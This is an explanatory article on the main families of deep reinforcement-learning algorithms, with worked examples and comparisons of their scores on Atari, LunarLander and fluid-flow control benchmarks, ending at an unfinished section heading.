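# Why different deep reinforcement-learning algorithms win on different tasks, and what benchmarks show about it

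## What are the main families of deep reinforcement-learning algorithms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right move. After each action, the program receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts to make high-scoring actions more likely. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to do this, which allows it to learn from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. In an early landmark paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network design on seven Atari games, using the same settings for every game.

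The main families of deep reinforcement-learning algorithms are Q-learning, policy gradients, evolutionary methods and planning by search. Methods in the same family share a way of turning experience into better behaviour. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) noted that different families do well in different domains. Explaining why requires knowing what each family computes.

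### States, actions and returns

The learner is called the *agent*, and what it acts on is called the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* (a screen image, a chess position, the joint angles of a robot), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward* (a single number) and the next state. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of Pong. Actions may be discrete, like joystick moves, or continuous, like the torque on a robot's knee.

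*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the rules that determine how one state leads to the next. The task adds the rewards, the starting states, the discounting and the stopping rule. The same simulated robot can therefore be given many tasks, and two of them can be very different learning problems.

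The agent's aim is to make the *return* large. The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards weighted less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Rewards count noticeably over about 1/(1−γ) steps, called the *discount horizon*, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 333 for γ = 0.997. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight when γ = 0.99 and 74% when γ = 0.997.

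A game of two moves is small enough to work through by hand. Each move is left or right, and the only reward comes after the second. Opening left pays 1 whatever the second move is. Opening right pays 0 if the second move is left and 2 if it is right. Suppose an agent that knows none of this tosses a coin for every move, and its first four episodes happen to cover all four routes:

| Episode | First move | Second move | Final reward |
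|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | 1 |
| 2 | left | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | left | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | 2 |

The best policy is to go right both times. But if the agent chooses its moves by coin toss, both first moves lead to an average reward of 1, so it can tell that going right first is better only if it takes some account of how well it will play afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the return of episode 4 from the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

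### Q-learning

Q-learning learns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. To act, the agent compares the estimates for the available actions and takes the highest. To learn, it looks at a single step of experience, in which action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

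r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best thing to do next. If the episode ends at that step, the target is the reward alone. The second half of the target is itself an estimate, and using the current estimate of a later state's value to train the estimate for an earlier state goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

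Suppose every estimate in the two-move game starts at zero, and the agent goes through the four episodes in order, overwriting each estimate with its target. Episode 1 gives the second move a value of 1, but the opening still gets 0 because the agent updates it first. In episode 2, the estimate for opening left rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Episodes 3 and 4 show that after opening right, left is worth 0 and right is worth 2. The agent again updates the opening before recording the 2, so after one pass the estimates are 0.9 for opening left and 0 for opening right. A second pass over the same episodes corrects this, because the target for opening right is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The bad outcome of episode 3 does not lower this target, which uses only the highest value among the second moves.

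The standard deep version is the deep Q-network, or DQN, from the 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues. It replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the last four frames of the game, since a single frame does not show which way things are moving, and outputs one estimate for each action. During training, the agent makes a random move with probability ε, which falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimate. The network trains on random batches of 32 steps drawn from a replay memory of the latest million frames. Random drawing breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring frames. It also lets the network reuse a step in many updates, as in the second pass of the two-move game.

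This kind of learning is *off-policy*, meaning the data may come from older policies or random moves even though the estimates are for the best known play. *On-policy* methods learn only from data the current policy has just produced.

One-step targets carry a reward backwards slowly, one state per update. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) describes the common remedy, the n-step return, which sums n actual rewards before bootstrapping, so that one reward reaches n earlier states at once.

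### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

A policy-gradient method has no need to rank actions by value. Its network puts out action probabilities directly, and training shifts the network's weights, written θ, along an estimate of

E[ R ∇ log π(a|s) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The method multiplies this direction by the return R that followed the action, then averages over the actions in the batch (written E). The higher the return, the more strongly the update favors the action that preceded it.

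For the two-move game, let one adjustable number x in each state set the probability of going right, as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). All three numbers start at 0, which gives a probability of one half. At that probability, the push on x is half the return, upwards if the agent went right and downwards if it went left. At the opening the four returns are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 1.8, so the average push is (−0.45 − 0.45 + 0 + 0.9)/4 = 0. x does not change there, because the two openings are equally good when the agent moves at random. In the state after opening right, the average push is (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 towards right. A step size of 4 turns this into x = 1 and a probability of 0.73. Opening right now gives an average reward of 2 × 0.73 = 1.46, against 1 for left, and a fresh batch of episodes will start to favour it. Plain policy gradients are on-policy in the sense that they need this fresh batch, since the old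 returns came from random moves.

Most current versions subtract a *baseline* from the return. The baseline is a learned estimate, V(s), of the average return from that state, so the difference estimates the action's *advantage*, or how much better it did than usual. In the state after opening right, V would be 1, so episode 3 has an advantage of −1 and episode 4 has an advantage of +1. The average push is still 0.25, but both episodes now contribute to it, whereas episode 3 contributed nothing before because its return was 0. A method that uses such an estimate to train a policy is called an *actor-critic* method, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic.

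A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, is the main algorithm in the 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues. Many copies of the agent play their own copies of the game in parallel, and this variety of experience does the steadying work that DQN leaves to the replay memory. A3C estimates the advantage over a stretch of k steps as

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

which bootstraps from the critic at the end of the stretch. So bootstrapping is not peculiar to Q-learning. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the reasons for it in actor-critic methods: it lowers variance and speeds up learning.

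Taking several gradient steps on one batch saves data but can wreck the policy by changing it too much. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is designed to limit this risk. It divides the new probability of each action by its probability when the agent took it, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the two-move game, the objective would stop rewarding increases in the probability of going right again after a first move right once that probability had risen from 0.5 to 0.6. PPO makes several passes over a batch with this limit in place, then discards the batch and collects a new one.

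### Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

Evolutionary methods treat the policy as a black box, adjusting its weights based only on its total reward. They don't use the timing of rewards or the actions that preceded them.

Evolution strategies (ES) draw n random perturbations ε₁ … εₙ, add each of them, scaled by σ, to the current weights, play a whole episode with every perturbed network, and record the returns F₁ … Fₙ. The update, with step size α, is

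θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

The weights move towards the perturbations that scored well, in proportion to their scores. The standard example is OpenAI's version, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues tested on Atari games and simulated robots in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

The two-move agent now has two weights, one per move, and goes right on a move whenever that move's weight is positive. The current weights are (0, 0) and σ is 1. If the four perturbations are (−1, −1), (−1, +1), (+1, −1) and (+1, +1), they produce exactly the four episodes in the table, with returns 1, 1, 0 and 2. The sum of the perturbations, weighted by their returns, is (0, 2), and dividing by four gives (0, 0.5). ES therefore raises the second weight and leaves the first alone, as the policy gradient did, but it uses only the four total returns, with no discount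 factor or value function. The results are similar because both methods estimate a gradient by adding noise and seeing what scores well. ES adds the noise to the weights, whereas policy gradients add it to the actions, and this changes how the variance of the estimate grows with episode length.

ES also doesn't need backpropagation, the procedure that computes exact gradients through a network. Salimans and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation per episode by about two thirds. If parallel machines share their random seeds beforehand, each can reconstruct the others' perturbations and has to send only its score. OpenAI used up to 1,440 such workers.

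A genetic algorithm (GA) uses no gradient. Such and colleagues tested a deliberately simple version on networks with over four million weights. In each generation, it scores a population of 1,000 networks and keeps the best few as parents. It then fills the next generation with copies of randomly chosen parents, adding Gaussian noise to every weight. It also carries over one unaltered copy of the best network so far, a practice called elitism. Because scores are noisy, the algorithm replays the top ten networks for 30 more episodes each to decide which is best.

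In the two-move game, with the same four networks and a single parent, the GA keeps (+1, +1) and discards the rest. The next generation is that network and three noisy copies of it, most of which will also play right, then right. ES combined all four results into a small step, whereas the GA moves straight to the best network. If the population had not included that network, the GA would have kept one that plays left first.

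### Planning by search

The families described so far train a network and then act directly on its output. Planning by search also tries out possible futures before each move. This requires a model, which predicts what would happen next. The model may be an exact simulator, such as the rules of chess, or a *learned model*, a network that predicts the environment. Methods without a model, including DQN, A3C and PPO, are called *model-free*.

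AlphaZero is the standard example with exact rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position the network gives a probability for each move and a single value, the expected outcome of the game. The search then grows a tree of positions from the current one by repeating three stages, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues set out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019):

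1. Selection: starting at the root, follow at every position the move with the highest value of Q + c · P · √N/(1 + n), until the path leaves the tree. Q is the average result of that move so far, P the network's probability for it, n its number of visits and N the visits to all moves from that position. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree and let the network evaluate it.
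3. Backup: pass that evaluation back up the path, updating the averages and visit counts.

The second term in the selection rule favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely visited. This term shrinks as visits accumulate, so selection depends more on the average values. When the search ends, the agent uses the visit counts to choose the move it plays.

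In the two-move game, a planner can run the four episodes in the simulator before it makes any real move. If each trial runs to the end of the game, the planner can use the actual outcome instead of the network's evaluation. Both openings then average 1, so neither looks better yet. But after the opening move right, the planner has recorded 0 for left and 2 for right, so the next trial that opens right will go right again and raise that opening's average to (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33. Further trials concentrate on that branch, and the planner chooses it because it has the most visits.

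AlphaZero gets its training data by playing against itself. The network learns to predict who won each game and to output move probabilities that match the search's visit counts. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training targets for the network.

MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues) plans by searching ahead without being given the rules. One part of its network turns past observations into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action, and a third gives move probabilities and a value. The internal state does not have to reproduce the screen or the board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and search results. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

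### Methods that cross the boundaries

The families overlap. Q-learning has to find the action with the highest estimated return, which is easy with 18 joystick moves but impractical with a torque that can take any value in a range. DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, trains an actor network to output the action that the critic rates highest. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that DDPG can be viewed as both an actor-critic method and approximate Q-learning. DDPG learns from a replay memory, so it is off-policy.

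TD3 and SAC are successors of this kind. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 to counter the overestimation caused by maximising over noisy value estimates. If two actions are both worth 1 but their estimates are 0.8 and 1.2, the maximum is 1.2, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the actor learns from more stable estimates.

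SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at every step, equal to α times the entropy of the policy. The agent then seeks a high return while staying as random as it can. In the two-move game with α = 1, the ideal policy under this objective, after moving right once, would move right again with probability 0.88 rather than 1. The revised version of SAC adjusts α automatically during training.

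DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learns a model of the environment from replayed experience, then trains an actor and a critic on trajectories generated by the model. These trajectories have a horizon of 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond it. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 has a learned model, but it uses the model only for training. In the real environment, it samples actions from the actor without the lookahead search that MuZero uses.

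### The benchmark suites and the human-normalised score

Researchers compare algorithms on benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with common rules. One suite, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), simulates the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the 210 × 160 pixel screen at 60 frames a second, and its reward is the change in the game's score. The number of games used varies by paper, with 7 in the first DQN paper, 13 in Such and colleagues' paper, 49 in the PPO paper and 57 in the MuZero paper.

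The Gym MuJoCo tasks are part of OpenAI's Gym library and run on the MuJoCo physics engine. The agent applies continuous forces to move simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The DeepMind Control Suite is another set of continuous-control tasks simulated in MuJoCo; *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks for DreamerV3. Procgen is a set of games with program-generated levels, so an agent can face levels it did not see in training.

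General Video Game AI (GVGAI) is a competition framework with 120 single-player and 60 two-player games, all written in a common description language. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues explain in *General Video Game AI* that the organisers test entries on unseen games to prevent entrants from tailoring agents to particular games. In the planning tracks, agents may use a simulator to roll a copy of the game state forward, and they have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Agents in the learning track don't have access to the simulator.

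Deep reinforcement-learning algorithms and benchmark suites are often developed together. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of algorithms whose designs align closely with a single benchmark: DQN with Atari, DDPG with MuJoCo, and AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, with Go.

Raw scores from different Atari games are not comparable, since one game counts in tens and another in hundreds of thousands. The usual conversion is the human-normalised score:

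(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, or 100%. For Bowling, Schrittwieser and colleagues report 23.11 for random play, 160.73 for the human and 260.13 for MuZero, so MuZero's normalised score is (260.13 − 23.11)/(160.73 − 23.11), or 172.2%. A score below zero means the agent did worse than random play, and there is no upper limit. The effect of one game point on the normalised score varies between games. In Double Dunk, only 2.15 points separate random play from the human reference, so one extra point adds about 47 percentage points, compared with less than one in Bowling.

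## Which algorithm wins on which Atari game?

The best-known comparison, from 2017, covers 13 Atari games. A3C had the highest score on four, and DQN, evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) on three each. On some games, picking the best of many random networks beat methods that had trained for days.

### Evolution strategies against A3C

The comparison grew out of one from 2017, when Salimans and colleagues trained ES on 51 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the step size) for every game. They copied A3C's network design and screen preprocessing, then compared their final scores with those Mnih and colleagues had published for A3C after one day of training.

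ES used 1 billion frames per game and A3C used 320 million, but the two used about the same amount of neural-network computation because ES needs less of it per frame. Running on 720 CPUs, ES finished training on a game in about an hour.

ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Many of the differences were enormous:

| Game | ES, 1 hour | A3C, 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 |
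| Gravitar | 805 | 270 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 13,752 |
| Star Gunner | 1,470 | 64,393 |

So two methods with similar totals had very different strengths. An average over all the games would have hidden this.

Salimans and colleagues had to add virtual batch normalization to the network to get these results with ES. Without it, randomly perturbed networks in some games took the same action whatever was on the screen, so they rarely found a reward. Virtual batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of screens. This makes an untrained network respond to small differences in the image, so the perturbed networks try a wider variety of actions.

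### A genetic algorithm and random search on 13 games

ES still follows an estimated gradient. Such and colleagues at Uber AI Labs tested whether a method with no gradient could compete by running their simple GA on 13 of the games. They ran it five times per game, with 1 billion frames per run to match ES. They averaged the score of each run's best network over 200 new episodes, then reported the median of the five averages for each game. For DQN, ES and A3C they used published scores.

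They chose the original DQN over its improved successors partly because their own GA also lacked the refinements that other researchers had developed for GAs.

The GA found good networks very early. On Skiing and Venture, its median score passed DQN's final score in the first generation, before any selection. This suggested that the GA might be doing no more than random sampling, so Such and colleagues added random search as a control. Random search draws networks from the same distribution as the GA's first generation and keeps the best one, without selecting parents or mutating them. It used roughly as many frames as the GA.

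In the table below, bold marks the best of the four trained methods. Higher scores are better in every game, including Skiing, where all scores are negative.

| Game | DQN | ES | A3C | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frames* | *200 million* | *1 billion* | *1 billion* | *1 billion* | *1 billion* |
| Amidar | **978** | 112 | 264 | 143 | 263 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 1,674 | **5,475** | 649 | 714 |
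| Asterix | 4,359 | 1,440 | **22,140** | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 1,562 | **4,475** | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | **1,267,410** | 911,091 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | **729** | 95 | −82 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 370 | 191 | 1,164 | **4,536** |
| Gravitar | 473 | **805** | 304 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | **11,200** | 94 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | **5,861** | 1,390 | 2,355 | 503 | 798 |
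| Skiing | −13,062 | −15,443 | −10,911 | −7,679 | **−6,502** |
| Venture | 163 | 760 | 23 | 488 | **969** |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 6,380 | **24,622** | 2,538 | 6,180 |

Compared with each of the other three trained methods separately, the GA scored higher on 6 of the 13 games. Its Skiing score was the best that Such and colleagues knew of from any algorithm, but it scored less than a fifth as much as DQN on Assault and Seaquest.

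The GA also beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection and mutation contributed to its performance.

Random search still did surprisingly well, beating DQN on three games (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), ES on three (Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing), and A3C on six (Enduro, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture).

Such and colleagues examined a high-scoring Frostbite policy that random search had found, and saw that it did not rely on a trivial trick such as holding the joystick in one direction. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between rows of icebergs that drift in different directions, while avoiding enemies. The large reward comes only when the player enters the finished igloo.

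Over its first two lives, the random policy built the igloo with a series of 17 actions, jumping down four rows of icebergs and back up three times. It went straight in and collected the reward. Then it did the same on the next, harder level, where it also picked up food for bonus points.

On Frostbite, random search took less than an hour to find a policy that scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. The policy's median score was 3,170 in 200 further tests with varied starts, so it did not depend on a single sequence of moves that happened to work once. Finding it was still lucky, because random search's median on Frostbite was only 1,164.

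Such and colleagues concluded that some Atari games may be easier than the low scores of leading algorithms suggest. If an untrained network can play Frostbite this well, DQN's low score there is due at least as much to how DQN learns as to the difficulty of the game. A later section discusses why evolutionary methods and random search do well on these games in particular.

The GA was still improving at 1 billion frames, so Such and colleagues let it run for 6 billion. Its score rose on every game, and it beat DQN on seven games, ES on eight and A3C on seven. It reached 6,220 on Frostbite, 1,422 on Venture and −5,541 on Skiing, and it narrowly beat ES on Kangaroo with 11,254. But its weakest games improved only a little, with Assault rising from 714 to 814 and Seaquest from 798 to 850.

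### A simpler evolution strategy

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had used a fairly elaborate version of ES. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested whether a basic version from the 1970s would do as well. At each step, the basic version tries 798 random perturbations of the network's weights, keeps the 50 that score best, and moves the weights to their weighted average. OpenAI's version uses all the perturbations, weighted by rank, and passes the result to a gradient-based optimiser.

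No public code existed for OpenAI's Atari experiments, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm with help from OpenAI. They ran both versions three times on each of eight games, for the equivalent of five hours on 800 CPUs. For each game, they ranked each version's three runs by score and compared runs of the same rank, which gave 24 comparisons. The basic version was significantly better in nine and significantly worse in seven, with eight ties.

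On Q*bert, the basic version found two ways to exploit the game. In the first, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues traced this to a known bug in which the game awards points for the enemy's death but doesn't count the agent's fall as a lost life, so the agent can repeat the trick forever.

The second bug was previously unknown. After the agent finishes the first level in a particular way, the game fails to advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score rises rapidly. The trick later worked on an original Atari console too. The agent scored close to a million points when the trick worked, but it failed in 22 of 30 test episodes. That run averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

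On other games, both versions of ES got stuck in local optima, strategies that no small change improves. In Seaquest, the agent steers its submarine to the bottom and fires left and right until it runs out of oxygen. In Enduro, a racing game, it keeps to the middle of the road and accelerates, sometimes bouncing off the car in front. Both strategies are easy to find and score far more than random play, so ES has difficulty moving past them. Seaquest and Enduro are two of the three games that DQN wins in the 13-game table.

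These experiments also show how unreliable a single published score can be. Salimans and colleagues had reported 147.5 for ES on Q*bert. After one hour, the three runs of the rebuilt version scored 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250. Its best run reached 12,775 after five hours, close to A3C's 13,752. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attributed the differences from the original results mainly to the limit on episode length, which OpenAI had adjusted during training and they had not.

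### Weaknesses of the 13-game table

Such and colleagues chose nine of the 13 games based on how ES had performed on them, so the set is not a random sample. ES had done well on Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Venture and Zaxxon, and badly on Amidar, Enduro, Seaquest and Skiing. They took the other four (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis) in alphabetical order.

The choice of games affects which algorithm wins. All three of DQN's wins are on games where ES was already known to be weak, and two of ES's three wins are on games where it was known to be strong. On the four games chosen alphabetically, A3C won three and ES won one. The table is good evidence that different methods do well on different games, but it can't be used to estimate how often each would win across Atari as a whole.

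The GA had a small advantage of another kind, because Such and colleagues chose its hyperparameters by trying 36 settings on six of the games in the table.

DQN also trained on fewer frames than the other methods, 200 million compared with 1 billion, but it used the most computation, with about five times as many passes through the network as the GA. It took seven to ten days to train, while the GA took about four hours on one desktop machine. Whether the comparison is unfair to DQN depends on whether frames, computation or time is the scarce resource.

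A3C's scores come from test episodes that began at positions sampled from human play, whereas the other methods began at the start of the game, after up to 30 steps of doing nothing. Starting from human positions is a harder test because the agent may never have reached them in training.

DQN's published scores from both ordinary and human starts suggest that the starting condition makes a large difference. DQN scored lower from human starts on all 12 games in the table that have both figures, for example 3,332 instead of 4,280 on Assault, 831 instead of 5,363 on Zaxxon, and 125 instead of 4,359 on Asterix. The table therefore probably understates A3C's performance. The earlier count of 23 games to 28 probably does too, since Salimans and colleagues also compared ES scores from ordinary starts with A3C scores from human starts.

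The number of games each algorithm wins also depends on which A3C run the table uses. Such and colleagues cite Salimans and colleagues for the A3C column, but the numbers match a longer run that Mnih and colleagues reported alongside their one-day run. On Zaxxon, the longer run scored 24,622 and the one-day run 2,659. With the one-day scores, DQN and ES would lead on four games each, the GA on three and A3C on two.

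Salimans and colleagues also trained A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update together, and tested it from the same starts as ES. If A2C replaced A3C in the comparison, it would lead on two of the 13 games, Asteroids and Atlantis. A2C trained on only 320 million frames, so this comparison is also unequal.

The DQN, ES and A3C columns have no error bars because the original papers did not report any. Some of the margins are tiny. The GA beat DQN on Gravitar by 476 to 473 and lost to A3C on Amidar by 263 to 264. Such and colleagues called all these comparisons preliminary for this reason, and a later section covers how many of the wins could be luck. Chance is a less plausible explanation for a gap like the one on Kangaroo, where ES scored 11,200 and A3C scored 94.

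### Atari scores since then

All of these scores are far below the state of the art, and some were out of date when the table appeared. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to DQN in one agent. It scored 5,131 on Amidar, 14,199 on Assault and 428,200 on Asterix, far above every entry for those games in the table.

Later agents need much less hardware. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six more improvements to Rainbow and trained the agent on 200 million frames within 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. Across 60 games, its interquartile mean (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores) was 7.4 times the human reference.

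However, the human reference is a modest target. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the score of a person with two hours of play. An agent called LBC averages 11,236% on the scale based on that score, but only 76.67% on a scale that sets the human world record at 100% and caps extreme scores.

More recent comparisons avoid some of the faults of the 2017 table. Fujimoto and colleagues trained five algorithms for 10 million frames each, ran each one ten times per game and reported confidence intervals. DreamerV3 had the highest average on Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis, while MR.Q, their own model-free algorithm, had the highest on Amidar.

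DreamerV3's lead over MR.Q is more certain on Asterix than on Atlantis. On Asterix, DreamerV3's interval of 6,251 to 8,354 is well above MR.Q's interval of 3,004 to 3,797. On Atlantis, DreamerV3 averaged 664,529 and MR.Q averaged 556,845, but DreamerV3's interval of 197,588 to 973,362 contains all of MR.Q's.

Some games that were hard for earlier algorithms are still hard. In 2026 SLM-Lab, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, published PPO scores for 12 of the 13 games after 10 million frames of training, leaving out Venture as too hard to explore. Its PPO agent scored 9,912 on Kangaroo, compared with 94 for A3C, and its 898 on Enduro beats every score in the 2017 table. But it scored only 301 on Frostbite and −19,340 on Skiing, both well below random search's 2017 scores. The conditions were somewhat harder than in 2017, since the simulator now repeats the agent's previous action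 a quarter of the time.

Skiing and Venture also belong to a set of ten games on which progress has been unusually slow. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) used this set to compare four agents at 200 million frames. The paper's own agent, Wayfarer, extends Q-learning with multi-step skills, such as climbing down a ladder. It learns these skills itself and can select each one as if it were a single action. The other agents were Rainbow, DreamerV3 and IQN, a relative of DQN that learns the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average.

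Wayfarer did better overall than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as DreamerV3. Its interquartile mean was 0.65, about two thirds of the human reference. The winner still changed from game to game. Wayfarer led on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, DreamerV3 on Solaris, and Rainbow on Skiing. On Pitfall!, no agent scored above zero.

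## When does Q-learning beat policy gradients, and when is it the reverse?

Q-learning tends to beat policy gradients when experience is hard to collect, because it can learn from the same step many times. Policy gradients have an advantage when the best policy involves randomness, as in many games with hidden information. Researchers long preferred policy gradients for continuous actions and considered them more stable, but newer versions of Q-learning have largely removed both weaknesses on standard benchmarks.

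Many comparisons of Q-learning with policy gradients use SAC to represent the first and PPO to represent the second. SAC is an actor-critic method, but its critic learns from a replay memory with bootstrapped targets, much as DQN does. Comparing it with PPO therefore tests off-policy value learning against on-policy learning, but can't show whether an explicit policy helps, because both algorithms have one.

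### Learning from old experience

Plain policy gradients need fresh data, whereas Q-learning can learn again from an old step as its estimates improve, because the stored reward and next state are valid whichever policy chose the action.

This should matter most when the agent can train for only a small number of steps, and LunarLander is a simple example. The agent fires the engines of a simulated spacecraft to land it gently, and a score of 200 counts as solving the task. SLM-Lab trained three algorithms for 300,000 frames each on the version with continuous engine power. SAC scored 208.6, PPO 165.5 and A2C −38.2.

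*A Comparative Evaluation of Value-Based and Policy-Gradient Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2026) found a similar pattern on the version with four discrete actions. DQN solved the task in 461 episodes, and Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation, solved it in 798. PPO, A2C and REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, all failed to solve it within their budgets, even though they used more experience. Both studies are small and cover one task, and neither shows that PPO would still be behind with a larger budget. They also compare whole algorithms, which differ in much more than their use of replay.

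Replay can't help if the memory contains no rewards. *A Learning Gap Between Neuroscience and Reinforcement Learning* (Wauthier, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) uses a maze with a single reward in one of two branches. The agent sees only part of the maze and gets nothing until it reaches the reward. In ten runs of each algorithm, PPO learned to reach it twice, while DQN and Rainbow never did.

PPO did much better with a different way of setting the network's starting weights, which made its first random moves more varied. It probably beat DQN here because it reached the reward by chance more often. Even then, it didn't learn to look for the clue showing which branch was correct, so it succeeded about as often as it would have by guessing.

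### Flow control: SAC against PPO

Experience is especially slow to collect when each step requires simulating a moving fluid. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) introduced FluidGym, a suite of such tasks. The agent controls jets, heaters or a rotating cylinder to reduce drag, improve a wing's lift or slow heat transfer. A step of the three-dimensional wing simulation takes 53 seconds on average on a data-centre GPU, and most agents trained for only 20,000 to 100,000 steps.

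When one agent controlled all the actuators, SAC earned a higher reward than PPO on 15 of 17 tasks. Becktepe and colleagues also tested multi-agent versions, in which each actuator or small group of actuators has its own agent and all the agents share one policy. In these versions, SAC and PPO won eight tasks each. The table shows the percentage improvement over the uncontrolled flow for some of the tasks.

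| Task | PPO | SAC | Multi-agent PPO | Multi-agent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, 3D, easy | −3.7 | 51.5 | 3.0 | **55.8** |
| Convection, 2D, easy | 17.2 | 15.0 | **20.0** | 12.3 |
| Convection, 2D, medium | 8.2 | **17.7** | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Convection, 2D, hard | 3.9 | **14.5** | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Small channel, easy | – | – | **20.7** | 17.1 |
| Small channel, medium | – | – | **19.3** | 17.3 |
| Small channel, hard | – | – | **12.0** | 8.9 |
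| Large channel, easy | – | – | **12.9** | 4.5 |
| Large channel, medium | – | – | 1.9 | **9.4** |
| Large channel, hard | – | – | 0.1 | **5.9** |

Multi-agent PPO did slightly better overall than SAC on turbulent flow through a channel. Becktepe and colleagues suggest that SAC gains less from reusing old data here because a multi-agent task produces many more new samples. Each simulation step gives one sample per agent, or 1,024 in the small channel and 4,096 in the large one.

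That is plausible, but their results only partly fit it. The large channel produces four times as many samples as the small one, yet SAC won two of three tasks there. On the medium and hard convection tasks, PPO matched SAC in the multi-agent version because SAC did much worse there, not because PPO improved.

The settings are another possible explanation. In the single-agent tasks, SAC made one update on a batch of 256 stored samples for every new sample, so it used each sample about 256 times on average. PPO used each one ten times. For the channel, Becktepe and colleagues limited SAC to one update per simulation step to avoid making too many updates. In the small channel, SAC therefore drew 256 samples for every 1,024 collected, using each one 0.25 times on average, while PPO still used each one ten times. The limit therefore removed most of SAC's usual advantage. Varying only the number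 of updates would show how much this mattered.

The benchmark used five runs per task and default settings for both algorithms, so the small differences are uncertain. The large ones, such as 51.5 against −3.7 on the wing, are harder to explain by chance.

### Finding the best of many actions

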